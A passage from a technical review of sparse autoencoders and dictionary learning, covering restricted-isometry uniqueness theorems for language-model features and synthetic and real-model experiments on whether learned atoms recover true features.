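A word's reading can depend heavily on context, as it did for "Beatles" and the surnames of the band's members. The autoencoder explained more than half of these words' variance in real samples, but almost none when a word appeared alone. In 81 per cent of the samples containing "Beatles", the other words improved its reconstruction. When the same context appeared without "Beatles", the ReLU and a negative bias suppressed the false reading for that word.

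Training can also adapt the dictionary to how often each feature occurs. Ruetz and Schnass's theorem on unequal frequencies allows larger overlaps between rarely used atoms, and rare features did overlap more in the toy models of Liu, Liu and Gore.

The loss function also matters. Borobia and colleagues trained small networks with two features per dimension and computed how many features could be active at once with every feature still readable by a linear rule with a threshold. At d = 200, networks trained with an L⁴ loss, which penalises large errors heavily, could handle 8 active features, compared with 6 for a random dictionary. Networks trained with an ordinary squared-error (L²) loss could handle only 1, because some of their atoms became very short. At d = 400, the L⁴ networks reached 10 and random dictionaries 8, a smaller relative advantage.

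### Signs and exact sparsity

The basis-pursuit guarantees for random supports assume random signs, but word counts and the activations of most sparse autoencoders are never negative. Enforcing nonnegativity raises the recovery thresholds of a Gaussian dictionary. In a trained dictionary, equal signs favour basis pursuit among atoms in a cluster, but they can hurt it if most atoms lean slightly in one direction, because the small overlaps add up.

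Random signs would also remove most of the benefit of co-occurrence. If two features always occur together but have independent random signs, their values are uncorrelated, so neither helps to predict the other. *Effects of sparsity and superposition on loss in simple autoencoders* (Basu Roy Chowdhury and Weiner, 2026) proves a related limit for autoencoders that output an odd power of each reading. Compared with always outputting zero, they can reduce the squared error by at most a constant times d. This holds for any distribution of supports, as long as the values are independent of the support and follow a symmetric bell-shaped distribution without strong correlations. The theorem does not cover strongly correlated nonnegative features, and a linear map can sometimes recover more than d of them at once.

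Exact sparsity is also doubtful, because some quantities in a network have a value on almost every input. Prieto and colleagues call these *value-coding* features and contrast them with *presence-coding* features, which mark whether something is there. They trained a network to give the direction from one American city to another. A linear probe on the network's internal vectors explained 98 per cent of the variance in the coordinates of held-out cities. Keeping only the directions that encode the coordinates reduced the network's accuracy from 98 to 93 per cent, while removing them reduced it to 22 per cent.

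Treating each of the 1,000 cities as a separate feature would place 1,000 atoms close to one plane, where any three are nearly linearly dependent. Two continuous features describe the same plane without this problem, but both are active for almost every city. The choice of features therefore affects both sparsity and uniqueness. Seeing the months form a circle in a plot is not enough to decide which description is right. Prieto and colleagues suggest checking whether the arrangement matches how the features occur together in the data.

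Shi and colleagues also allow a residual in h for noise and for structure that the dictionary does not capture. Its effect depends on which atoms are active. When the overlap in the cluster is 0.9, a residual of length 0.1 can cause a coefficient error of about 0.38.

### Measurements on supports that occur

Liu, Liu and Gore computed their statistics on language models from weight matrices alone, as did Borobia and colleagues, and weights don't show which atoms are active together. A direct test would take the supports from real inputs and compute the smallest singular value of W_S for each. Comparing these values with those for random supports of the same sizes in the same dictionary would show whether co-occurrence makes conditioning worse. Repeating the test with a Gaussian dictionary of the same shape would show how much of any difference comes from the dictionary itself. The most important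 result would be how often the value is very small, since the average can hide a few common but badly conditioned topics.

Good conditioning of the active atoms would not be enough, because an inactive atom may lie close to them. The same test should therefore also check the shortest dual certificate for each real support and its signs. Where that certificate fails, solving the linear program would show whether it recovers the sparse code.

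The average squared error of a linear readout depends on how often and how strongly pairs of features are active together, but not on the statistics of larger groups. Let A be the interference matrix, with zeros on its diagonal, and let C contain the average of xᵢxⱼ for every pair of features. Borobia and colleagues show that the average squared error is the trace of AᵀAC. This average does not show whether the error is spread evenly across supports or comes from a few of them.

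The true supports in a language model are unknown, so these tests would have to use supports from a sparse autoencoder. This could make the results look too good. Limiting an autoencoder to a few atoms per input favors codes that replace a cluster of similar active features with one or two of its members. The recorded supports would then be better conditioned than the true ones. The word autoencoders of Prieto and colleagues avoid this problem because their supports and dictionary are known, so they are a natural place to try the tests first.

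## Restricted isometry as an assumption about language-model features

Measurements from a model's weights don't determine how well conditioned its feature directions are on the sets of features that are active together in real text. Some theories of features assume that the conditioning is good. In *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026) assume a lower restricted isometry bound and prove that a language model satisfying it has essentially one efficient set of features, which they call atomic.

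### The postulate and the uniqueness theorem

Let h(t) be the vector that a model produces for a text t. The postulate is that h(t) = Wx(t) holds exactly for every text. Each code x(t) is nonnegative with at most k active atoms, W has n atoms of length one, and for some constant γ > 0

‖Wv‖ ≥ γ‖v‖ for every 2k-sparse v.

This is the lower half of the restricted isometry inequality at order 2k, with γ² in place of 1 − δ_2k. It makes each code unique when W is known.

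To show that W itself is unique, Peng and colleagues add a *richness* condition. For every set S of k atoms, the codes that occur on S must not fit into finitely many proper subspaces of the k-dimensional space of all codes on S. Now suppose that a competing dictionary V, with n′ atoms and at most k′ of them active, also reproduces every h(t) exactly and satisfies the lower bound at order 2k′. The theorem has three parts:

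- k′ is at least k.
- If n′ = n and k′ = k, then V has the same atoms as W, up to their order.
- If n′ is smaller than n, then k′ is at least 2k, so the smaller dictionary uses at least twice as many atoms on some text.

The factor of two can't be improved when k = 1. In four dimensions, let W contain the four coordinate vectors and (1, 1, 0, 0)/√2, with one atom active at a time. Without the fifth atom, the dictionary still reproduces every vector, but it needs two atoms wherever the fifth was active.

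### The matching argument

The proof first shows that every set of k atoms of W lies in the span of some k′ atoms of V. For a given support S, the codes that a particular set of k′ atoms of V can reproduce form a subspace. There are finitely many sets of k′ atoms, so by richness at least one of these subspaces contains all the codes on S.

Each atom of W therefore has a k′-sparse code in V, and the lower bound makes that code unique. Link each atom of W to the atoms of V that its code uses. If k′ is at most 2k − 1, the links have two properties:

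1. Any s ≤ 2k atoms of W are independent, so together they use at least s atoms of V.
2. Any k or fewer atoms of W lie in the span of one set of k′ atoms, so together they use at most 2k − 1 atoms of V.

By Hall's marriage theorem, every atom of W can have its own partner among its links unless some group of them uses fewer atoms of V than it has members. A smallest such group has at least 2k + 1 members, and after removing one member r, the others can all have different partners. We can then build a tree from r by adding the other members one at a time, joining each to an earlier member that also uses its partner. Each edge of the tree corresponds to a different atom of V, which both ends of the edge use.

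A subtree with 2k + 1 members has 2k edges. Its members split into two sides with every edge running between them, and the smaller side has at most k members. The members of the smaller side together use all 2k atoms of V on the edges, which contradicts the second property. Every atom of W therefore has its own partner, and V has at least n atoms.

For almost every W, a stronger result holds when n′ is larger than d:

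k′ ≥ 1 + (d − 1)(n − n′)/n.

In the running example (d = 1,024 and n = 16,384), a competitor with a tenth fewer atoms would need at least 104 active atoms, whatever k is. The proof counts free parameters. W has n(d − 1), while a competitor has n′(d − 1) for its own atoms and at most k′ − 1 for each atom of W that it encodes. If the competitor has fewer parameters than W, it can match only an exceptional W.

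Peng and colleagues used AI to prove the final versions of their theorems and provide computer-checked proofs in Lean.

### Near-parallel atoms and the lower constant

The uniqueness proof uses the lower bound only to show that small sets of atoms are linearly independent, so any positive γ is enough. The size of γ matters when the reconstruction is approximate.

A single pair of atoms can force γ to be small. If two atoms have cosine c > 0, put coefficients 1/√2 and −1/√2 on them. The resulting vector has squared length 1 − c, so

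γ² ≤ 1 − c.

If two atoms have a cosine of 0.9, γ is at most 0.32, and if they have a cosine of 0.99, it is at most 0.1. A network might well place a specific feature, such as "dog", this close to a more general one, such as "animal". Moderate overlaps can also combine to lower γ. If a parent atom has cosine 0.3 with each of ten children that are orthogonal to each other, γ² is at most 1 − 0.3√10 ≈ 0.05, although for any one parent-child pair alone the limit would be 0.7.

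Parent and child features also violate richness. If a child feature is active only when its parent is, no text activates the child on a support that omits the parent. The codes on such a support all have a zero in the child's position, so they fill only a proper subspace. The atoms are then no longer unique. For a parent atom p and a child atom q, and any λ ≥ 0,

x_p p + x_q q = (x_p + λx_q)p + x_q(q − λp).

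Both sides use two atoms with nonnegative coefficients and are active on the same texts. If p and q are orthogonal, choosing λ = 1 gives the child a cosine of about −0.71 with its parent, so γ² is at most 0.29. The same activations can therefore come from dictionaries with quite different values of γ.

Taken literally, richness fails for any model with a finite vocabulary and a maximum input length, because such a model has finitely many inputs, and finitely many codes lie on finitely many lines. A finite version of the proof works if each support has more than (k − 1) times as many codes in general position as V has supports. For k = k′ = 30 and n = n′ = 16,384, that comes to about 10¹⁸⁹ texts in total. Fewer may be enough, but Peng and colleagues used about 90 million in their experiments.

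### The evidence for the lower bound

Peng and colleagues support the bound by noting that random Gaussian matrices satisfy it with high probability once d is of order log n, for fixed k and γ. They do not measure γ for a language model. Their largest sparse autoencoder for one model has 131,072 atoms in 3,072 dimensions and allows 128 active atoms. For a Gaussian dictionary of that shape, the earlier singular-value calculation guarantees that all codes are unique only up to k = 61, where γ may be close to zero. Trained directions also form clusters, unlike Gaussian ones.

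They also compared 22 directions from each of two autoencoders, chosen for words beginning with "a" or with particular pairs of letters such as "ab". The median cosine between these directions was 0.144 in an autoencoder with 32,768 atoms and 0.008 in one with 131,072. This agrees with their view that small dictionaries mix a parent with its children and large ones separate them. But γ depends on the worst combination of atoms, so a median cosine is of little help in estimating it.

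### The recovery principle

The number of atomic features is unknown and probably larger than any autoencoder. Peng and colleagues therefore prove a *recovery principle* for dictionaries that are too small. Let pᵢ be the fraction of texts on which atom i is active, and let T(m) be the sum of these fractions over all atoms except the m most frequent. Take a dictionary with m atoms, trained with the correct k, whose reconstruction error is within a constant factor of the best possible. It recovers the direction of atom i, and approximately the texts on which the atom is active, whenever

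pᵢ ≥ C·T(m).

The constant C does not depend on m or n. The theorem assumes that exactly k atoms are active on every text, that their coefficients have a well-behaved density, and that no atom always accompanies another. A second theorem covers parent and child features. It guarantees that we can recover when each feature is active, but not the feature's direction.

In the proof, the lower bound prevents the best code from changing abruptly between nearby vectors, so there is a region where the small dictionary uses one fixed support. The atoms in that support must then have nearly the same span as the true atoms. Intersecting several such spans isolates individual atoms.

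The constant is far too large for practical use. At k = 32, the smallest value in the language-model experiments, the proof's formulas give C larger than 10³⁰⁰⁰ even with γ = 1. Even with a moderate constant, the theorem would guarantee only a small share of the atoms. If frequencies follow a power law with exponent 1.6, the number of guaranteed atoms grows like m^0.375, which is about 80 for m = 131,072, ignoring the constant.

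In simulations, autoencoders recovered much more than this. With 4,096 Gaussian atoms in 512 dimensions, eight active atoms and an exponent of 1.6, about 95 per cent of the features in each smaller autoencoder had activation patterns that matched those of features in every larger one. At k = 8, C still exceeds 10¹⁹⁰, so the theorem does not explain this success.

### Tests on two embedding models

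The recovery principle suggests that common features should reappear in larger autoencoders and in autoencoders trained on different data. Peng and colleagues tested this on gemini-embedding-2 and llama-embed-nemotron-8b, two models that turn texts into vectors of 3,072 and 4,096 dimensions. They trained autoencoders with 512 to 131,072 atoms and paired directions one to one between autoencoders, counting a pair as a match if their cosine similarity was at least 0.7.

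In the autoencoders with 4,096 atoms, 73 per cent of the directions for the Gemini model and 69 per cent for the Nemotron model had a match in every larger autoencoder. These shares fell to 59 and 64 per cent when the autoencoders with 4,096 atoms allowed 128 active atoms instead of 32. In the three largest autoencoders tested for persistence, a randomly chosen persistent feature (one with these matches) was more frequent than a randomly chosen other feature 80 to 92 per cent of the time.

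They also trained autoencoders with 16,384 atoms on five different collections of text. Pairs of these autoencoders shared 26 to 59 per cent of their directions. The baseline was principal component analysis, which finds orthogonal directions of greatest variance. At most 15 per cent of its directions matched, with a median of 1 per cent. This baseline is easy to beat, because principal components can rotate freely among directions of similar variance. Cluster centres from the same data would be harder to beat.

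A third test used known hierarchies of word prefixes, places and species. On average, detection at every level of each hierarchy was best with 65,536 or 131,072 atoms. For some letters, the first-letter feature got worse at medium sizes and recovered at large ones. The dip disappeared when the smaller autoencoders could use as many active atoms as the largest, so the limit on active atoms probably caused it.

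Paulo and Belrose found that autoencoders trained on the same data from different random starting points learn different features. Peng and colleagues repeated this comparison for the Gemini model.

| Atoms in the autoencoder | Directions matched after changing the random seed | Directions matched in every larger autoencoder |
|---|---|---|
| 512 | 91.8% | 59.2% |
| 4,096 | 87.0% | 72.6% |
| 32,768 | 54.5% | 48.5% |

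When two dictionaries of 32,768 atoms differ only in their training seed, almost half of the directions in one have no match in the other. Under the recovery principle, these would be rarer features that a dictionary of this size cannot isolate. But they could equally be directions with no counterpart in the model, and the test does not distinguish the two possibilities.

Two random directions in 3,072 dimensions practically never have a cosine of 0.7, so the matches are not accidental. Shi and colleagues report that autoencoders whose directions barely move from their random starting values score close to fully trained ones on several common evaluations. But two such autoencoders with independent starting values would fail the matching test.

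A cosine threshold of 0.7 is still too lenient to identify an atom, because an equal mixture of a parent and an orthogonal child has cosine 0.707 with the parent and so counts as a match.

The tests support the claim that sparse autoencoders find many common directions reproducibly, but do not measure restricted isometry. In the earlier dictionary of near-identical pairs, for example, paired atoms overlap by 0.99, so γ is at most 0.1. An autoencoder could learn one direction midway between the atoms of each pair and lose little accuracy. Autoencoders of every size, seed and training set could then agree almost perfectly without separating the true features.

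For the existing autoencoders, a quick check is to compute the largest absolute cosine between two directions in the same dictionary, which gives an upper limit on that dictionary's γ. Finding a lower limit is much harder, as it is for any restricted isometry constant.

### Compressed sensing as one step in a larger argument

*A unifying framework from neural superposition to sparse interpretable codes* (Klindt, O'Neill and colleagues, 2026) uses compressed sensing as the second of three steps. The first step applies identifiability theory, according to which networks trained for classification recover the underlying variables of their data up to a linear map. The second separates these variables with sparse coding, and the third tests whether people can understand the results.

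The preprint *From superposition to sparse codes* (Klindt, O'Neill and colleagues, 2025) details the second step. It states that recovery is possible with high probability when d exceeds a constant times k log(n/k), and it plots this boundary with the constant set to 1. In the running example, the plotted boundary is at k ≈ 243, but basis pursuit with a Gaussian dictionary typically fails beyond about k = 168.

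The preprint does not state a restricted isometry condition for the network's own matrix. A formula that depends only on d, n and k gives the same result for a Gaussian dictionary as for one in which every atom appears twice, even though no nonzero code is unique in the second dictionary.

Linearity has some direct support. Klindt and colleagues added an image model's vectors for a picture of an elephant and a picture of a pink ball. The sum was close to the vector for a picture of both, and about ten such examples gave similar results. The researchers acknowledge that compressed sensing assumes a known matrix, which is unrealistic for a network. They also note that their identifiability theorem assumes as many variables as dimensions. Sparse coding is needed when there are more variables, so the theorem does not yet establish the linear map that sparse coding requires.

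They suggest that autoencoders may find different features because their encoders are too simple to find the best sparse codes. Peng and colleagues instead attribute the differences to dictionaries that are too small or have the wrong limit on the number of active atoms. Under both explanations, there is still a single true dictionary, and the disagreement comes from the method used to find it.

*Representational Atoms in Neural Networks* (2026) bases its conditions for uniqueness and for recovery by ℓ1 minimisation on coherence, which can be measured. It also warns that restricted isometry at order k, which follows from (k − 1)μ < 1, does not make codes unique. The colour atoms, with μ = 1/2, meet that condition at k = 2, but their two-colour codes are not unique when coefficients may be negative. Conditions based on coherence are again subject to the square-root limit. For 131,072 atoms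 in 3,072 dimensions, they can guarantee uniqueness only up to k = 28, while the Gemini autoencoder of that size uses 128 active atoms.

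## Recovery experiments with known and learned dictionaries

Two autoencoders can learn the same direction even if the language model does not use it, and nobody knows the model's true directions to check against. Synthetic data avoid this problem because researchers choose W and the codes x themselves, give an algorithm only the vectors h = Wx, and compare its output with the true W and x. They can also test learning the atoms separately from finding each vector's code, whereas an autoencoder does both at once.

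### Held-out combinations of features

Barin-Pacela and colleagues fill a d by n matrix with independent standard normal entries and scale each row to length one, so the atoms have similar but not identical lengths. Each code has k active features with values drawn uniformly between 0 and 1. Feature 1 appears only with features from the first half of the list in the training data, and only with features from the second half in the test data. A method that has learned the features that usually appear with feature 1, instead of feature 1 itself, will fail the test.

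The colour atoms show how this happens. Suppose the training data contain mixtures of red with green and of green with blue, but never red with blue. For a stored point (u, v), the reading u + v/√3 equals the red content minus the blue content. In training, it therefore equals the red content when red is mixed with green, and is never positive when green is mixed with blue. A rule that reports strong red when the reading is above 1/2 makes no mistakes on these data. For mixtures of red and blue with both contents uniform between 0 and 1, however, the rule detects only a quarter of the cases where red is above 1/2. Minimising the sum of nonnegative coefficients recovers all three kinds of mixture, because at most two colours are ever active.

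Barin-Pacela and colleagues trained an autoencoder on a three-feature example of this kind. After they added a layer to its encoder, it recovered the training combinations almost perfectly but assigned every point of the held-out combination to one of the training combinations.

Their main measure is the *mean correlation coefficient*. They correlate the values of each learned unit with those of each true feature across many samples, match units one to one with features to maximize the total correlation, and average the correlations over the matched pairs. A score of 1 means the method has recovered the codes up to order and scale.

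### The transition with the true dictionary

To find codes one input at a time, Barin-Pacela and colleagues use FISTA, an iterative algorithm that solves the Lasso problem afresh for each h. With the true dictionary, its score rises sharply to nearly 1 as d/n grows. They tested n = 50, 100 and 200 with k = 3, 5 and 10, and the rise became steeper at larger n, as the theory of phase transitions predicts. They place it at about

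d ≈ 2k ln(n/k).

For n = 100 and k = 10, this rule gives 46 dimensions, while the statistical dimension for basis pursuit is about 33, so the rule is conservative. In the running example, it would allow k ≈ 100 instead of 168.

Sparse autoencoders also improved as d/n grew, but their scores levelled off between 0.2 and 0.5, even when d was ample. Part of the shortfall comes from the encoder, which is a single thresholded linear map. At n = 100, k = 10 and d = 47, the interference from ten active features has a standard deviation of about 0.27, while the features' values average only 0.5. The encoder would therefore miss many weak features even if its atoms were correct.

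More data did not help the autoencoders. At the same sizes, Barin-Pacela and colleagues raised the number of training samples from 100 to 100,000. ReLU autoencoders and TopK autoencoders, which keep the k largest readings, stayed between 0.35 and 0.45. JumpReLU autoencoders, which set readings below a learned threshold to zero, fell from about 0.45 to below 0.1. Classical dictionary learning, which alternates between solving for the codes and updating the atoms, rose from about 0.5 to 0.98 by 1,000 samples.

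### Running the solver on the autoencoder's dictionary

A low score could come from wrong atoms or from a poor encoder. To separate the two, Barin-Pacela and colleagues froze the dictionary of a trained autoencoder, discarded its encoder and ran FISTA on the frozen atoms. In a second version, FISTA started from the encoder's output instead of zero. The table gives typical scores.

| Dictionary | How the code is found | Score |
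|---|---|---|
| True | FISTA | 0.95 or higher |
| Classical dictionary learning, small n | FISTA | 0.75–0.95 |
| Autoencoder | Its own encoder | 0.15–0.4 |
| Autoencoder | FISTA, from zero | 0.15–0.4 |
| Autoencoder | FISTA, from the encoder's output | 0.15–0.4 |

The first row shows that the solver works when the atoms are right. The encoder makes errors, but removing them by running the same solver on the autoencoder's atoms hardly changes the score, so the atoms must be wrong.

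The choice of λ, the weight on the ℓ1 norm, does not explain the result. Barin-Pacela and colleagues varied it over three orders of magnitude. At n = 5,000, the best setting raised the score with a frozen dictionary from about 0.25 to 0.4, while the score with the true dictionary was about 0.95. Correcting the lengths of the learned atoms made no difference, so the error lies in their directions.

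TopK is an exception at small n. At n = 100, about 90 per cent of its atoms were close to true ones, and it scored about 0.87 on the held-out combinations. In the experiment on training data, it scored 0.35 to 0.45 at the same n and k. These results are hard to reconcile, so TopK's performance may depend heavily on training details.

At large n, every method that had to learn the dictionary failed. With n = 5,000, the average cosine between learned and true atoms was 0.2 to 0.35 for both classical dictionary learning and the autoencoders. A TopK autoencoder activated ten features, the correct number, but only 3 per cent of them were the right ones. At n = 10,000, classical dictionary learning scored about 0.3, while using the true dictionary still gave 0.95 or more.

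Barin-Pacela and colleagues conclude that dictionary learning at scale is the main open problem, but their large tests are weak evidence for this because they used only 5,000 training samples. With k = 10 and n = 10,000, each feature is active in about five samples. At n = 100, classical dictionary learning needed about 1,000 samples, or 100 activations per feature. The same number of activations at n = 10,000 would take 100,000 samples. The experiment that varied the amount of data covered only n = 100.

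### Good reconstruction from the wrong atoms

*A Dominant Diffuse Phase in the Sparse Autoencoder Phase Diagram* (Plascencia, 2026) follows a protocol that Lionel Levine proposed as an open problem. It uses 256 random atoms in 64 dimensions, with about eight active at a time and coefficients between 1 and 2. Some features are paired so that the "child" can be active only when its "parent" is. Each ordinary feature is active in about 8,000 of the 262,144 training samples, so lack of data cannot explain the failures the paper reports.

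The protocol tests when an autoencoder recovers the true atoms and when it merges a parent and child into one atom. It covers 165 combinations of the fraction of nested pairs, the sparsity penalty and the number of learned atoms, with 20 random starts for each. Recovery requires every true atom to have its own learned atom, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.95 between the two.

Plascencia ran ten of the 165 settings, for a total of 200 fits. None recovered the dictionary or merged a pair, and only 0.42 per cent of true atoms had a match. The median cosine between a true atom and the nearest learned one ranged from 0.47 to 0.73 across settings. It would be about 0.34 with 256 random atoms in place of the learned ones, so training moved the atoms towards the true ones but left them far from matching.

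Yet reconstruction was nearly perfect, with an error of at most about 0.1 per cent of the signal's squared length. This was possible because the codes had between 75 and 123 active atoms on average, while the true codes had eight or fewer. In 64 dimensions, any 64 independent atoms can reproduce every vector, so accurate reconstruction with that many atoms is almost no evidence that their directions are correct.

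With eight active atoms out of 256, the statistical dimension is about 37, well below the 64 measurements available, so basis pursuit with the true dictionary would usually succeed and compressed sensing theory does not predict this failure. Training twice as long raised the median cosine only from 0.727 to 0.729. Training on small random batches instead of the full data set gave 0.739 and was 64 times faster. Plascencia then ran all 165 settings this way, for 3,300 fits, and again found no recovery and no merging. In a third of those fits the autoencoder had only 128 atoms, so full recovery was impossible.

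The study used one random dictionary and one type of autoencoder, with a ReLU encoder and an ℓ1 penalty. Unlike the experiments by Barin-Pacela and colleagues, it did not run a per-input solver on the learned atoms. Nested child features were also 32 times rarer than the others, so the experiment cannot separate the effects of nesting and rarity.

Other autoencoders show the same gap between reconstruction and recovery. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) used 3,200 random atoms in 100 dimensions and gave each autoencoder the correct number of atoms and of active features (20 active). Three of the four types explained 67 to 73 per cent of the variance but recovered almost no true features. For two such types, Shi and colleagues report that only 3 true directions had a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with a learned direction when all features were equally frequent. When frequencies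 varied widely, 7 to 9 per cent did, almost all of them among the most frequent features.

The fourth type, TopK, recovered nearly all the atoms when the features were equally frequent. This is surprising because basis pursuit would typically fail at this size even if it were given the true dictionary. For k = 20, the statistical dimension is about 135, or 117 with nonnegative coefficients, but only 100 dimensions are available. An algorithm can therefore learn the atoms from many samples even when basis pursuit typically fails to recover individual codes.

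### An encoder that corrects itself

Vompa keeps the learned dictionary but replaces the single-pass encoder. The *IHT-SAE* starts from the output of a TopK encoder. It then computes the residual, the part of h that the current code fails to reproduce, takes its inner product with every atom, adds a multiple of the results to the code and keeps the k largest values. Repeating these steps corrects for interference between atoms, as a per-input solver does, and training sets the size of each correction.

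Vompa compared it with the single-pass TopK encoder and with a *matching pursuit* autoencoder, which picks one atom at a time and subtracts its contribution. The synthetic data had 1,024 random atoms in 128 dimensions and up to 49 active features, with and without noise. Refinement identified the active features better than a single pass. With the true dictionary and nonnegative coefficients, the limit for ℓ1 minimisation is about 33 active features, so no method of that kind could succeed over the whole range tested.

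The scoring was lenient. Vompa matched each true atom to the learned atom with the largest absolute cosine, so one learned atom could match several true ones, and a match could have a low absolute cosine.

Vompa also trained the three types on activations from CLIP, an image model, and Qwen3-4B, a language model. On CLIP, sixteen refinement steps raised the explained variance from 0.70 to 0.76, and matching pursuit did equally well. On Qwen3-4B, all three explained 99.9 per cent of the variance, but replacing the model's activations with the reconstructions raised its prediction loss by 0.10 for TopK, 0.13 for sixteen refinement steps and 0.04 for matching pursuit. Vompa attributes the difference to the language model's coefficients, a few of which are far larger than the rest. This pattern suits matching pursuit because it takes the largest coefficients first.

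### Atoms with fixed zeros

The dictionary itself can also have a structure that makes codes unique. Mendoza-Smith (2026), in *Expander Sparse Autoencoders*, allows each atom only c nonzero coordinates, at positions chosen at random before training. In such a pattern, small sets of atoms should touch many different coordinates. Suppose that any j ≤ 2k atoms touch at least (1 − ε)cj coordinates, and let β be √c times the largest absolute entry of any atom. Mendoza-Smith proves that every k-sparse code is unique if

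2β²ε < 1.

When there are few collisions, most coordinates of h receive a contribution from only one active atom, and β limits how much of an atom's weight can be on the coordinates where atoms collide.

The trained models do not meet this condition. The main experiments use 4,096 atoms in 512 dimensions with k = 64. With c = 50, 128 atoms have 6,400 nonzero entries in only 512 coordinates, so ε is at least 0.92. Since β is never below 1, no choice of weights can satisfy the condition. Mendoza-Smith measured the relevant quantities, found them well above the threshold in every model tested, and presents the theorem as motivation for the design. By the same count, the theorem can apply only when k ≤ 146 in the running example, where c = 7.

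The controls test whether the pattern of zeros matters. The *clustered* mask confines each atom to one of a few separate blocks of coordinates, like the block-diagonal dictionaries discussed earlier. The *pruned* version trains an ordinary autoencoder, keeps the largest entries of each atom and trains again. The table gives results for layer 3 of Pythia-70M. The performance column shows how much of the model's predictive ability remains when the reconstruction replaces the model's activations.

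| Dictionary | Relative reconstruction error | Performance kept | Features that never activate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.34 | 95% | 0.6% |
| Random mask, c = 7 | 0.54 | 82% | 0.1% |
| Random mask, c = 200 | 0.42 | 90% | 0.7% |
| Clustered mask, c = 200 | 0.52 | 83% | 6.2% |
| Pruned, c = 200 | 0.36 | 93% | 0.4% |

Varied supports therefore do better than clustered ones with equally many zeros, but supports learned from data do better still.

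Mendoza-Smith also ran orthogonal matching pursuit on frozen dictionaries, as Barin-Pacela and colleagues did with FISTA, but here it helped. It cut the reconstruction error on Pythia-70M by 15 to 25 per cent and, on Llama-3.2-1B with c = 7, raised the share of performance kept from 61 to 73 per cent. This is compatible with the FISTA result because the two experiments measure different things. A better solver can use the same atoms to approximate h more closely, whether or not those atoms are the network's features.

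The mask is a property of the autoencoder, and we have no reason to expect a language model's own directions to have zeros in the same random places. Even if the theorem applied, it would prove only that codes are unique in the learned dictionary, not that the dictionary's atoms are the right ones.

### Probing Pythia-70M and Gemma-2-2B

Barin-Pacela and colleagues also tried classical dictionary learning on two language models. They learned 2,048 atoms for the 512-dimensional layer 4 of Pythia-70M and 16,384 atoms for layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B. Since the true codes are unknown, they measured how accurately a simple classifier labeled texts from each method's codes. The table gives the average accuracy over eight data sets.

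| Input to the classifier | Pythia-70M | Gemma-2-2B |
|---|---|---|
| Raw activations | 92.21% | 95.62% |
| Sparse autoencoder | 92.21% | 94.63% |
| Classical dictionary learning | 92.38% | 95.79% |

On Gemma-2-2B, dictionary learning beat the autoencoder on all eight data sets, by 0.3 to 2.2 points, and beat raw activations on six. On Pythia-70M, its lead over raw activations amounts to about 14 texts out of 8,000.

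These results show that per-input solving is practical with 16,384 atoms, but they are only indirect evidence about recovery. A classifier needs only some combination of units that correlates with the label, so it can be accurate even when the codes are not recovered. In the synthetic experiments at n = 10,000, a linear readout trained on the true codes scored only 0.07 for recovering them. But its estimate of feature 1 ranked an input where that feature was strong above one where it was not about 93 per cent of the time, even on held-out combinations.

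Another limit of the language-model test is that its training and test texts contain the same kinds of concept combinations. The failures in synthetic data appeared when the test combinations were withheld from training, and Barin-Pacela and colleagues note that no public benchmark withholds known combinations of concepts.

### What a fair test would vary

The experiments with the true dictionary use random matrices, so their sharp transition confirms theorems about such matrices. Donoho and Tanner had already measured this transition with millions of linear programs. The new results concern learning, and they come from data whose atoms are random and usually independent of one another. *Beyond SAEs* (2026) varies the number of atoms from 3,072 to 12,288 in 768 dimensions, reaching the running example's sixteen atoms per dimension, but it still draws the atoms from a Gaussian distribution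 and activates them independently with equal probability.

The most important change would be to the geometry of the dictionary. A test could use clusters of similar atoms, or the word autoencoders of Prieto and colleagues. Basis pursuit can fail on clusters, so the score with the true dictionary would then measure whether it recovers the codes, whereas with Gaussian atoms the score only checks the solver.

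Supports should also follow the patterns found in text. Shi and colleagues describe a benchmark by Chanin and Garriga-Alonso that combines hierarchies, correlated features and very unequal frequencies. It has 16,384 true directions in 768 dimensions, but the trained dictionaries have only 4,096 atoms, so they are too small to represent every direction, as is probably also the case for language models. Comparing random and clustered atoms under both independent and correlated supports would show which departure from the theory harms recovery.

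Each setting should be tested at several values of k on both sides of the predicted transition. With only one value, a low score may reflect the limit of ℓ1 minimisation instead of a fault in the autoencoder, as may be the case with 3,200 atoms in 100 dimensions. The number of activations per feature should stay fixed as n grows, or a shortage of data will look like a failure to scale.

Experiments should also compare every method with the frozen-dictionary control and score atoms and codes separately. Atom scores need a baseline from a random dictionary of the same shape and a check for duplicates. *SynthSAEBench* (2026) checks for duplicates by finding the true feature nearest to each learned atom, then dividing the number of different features found by the number of learned atoms. A dictionary of ten atoms that all point towards one frequent feature would score well on average cosine but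 only 0.1 on this measure.
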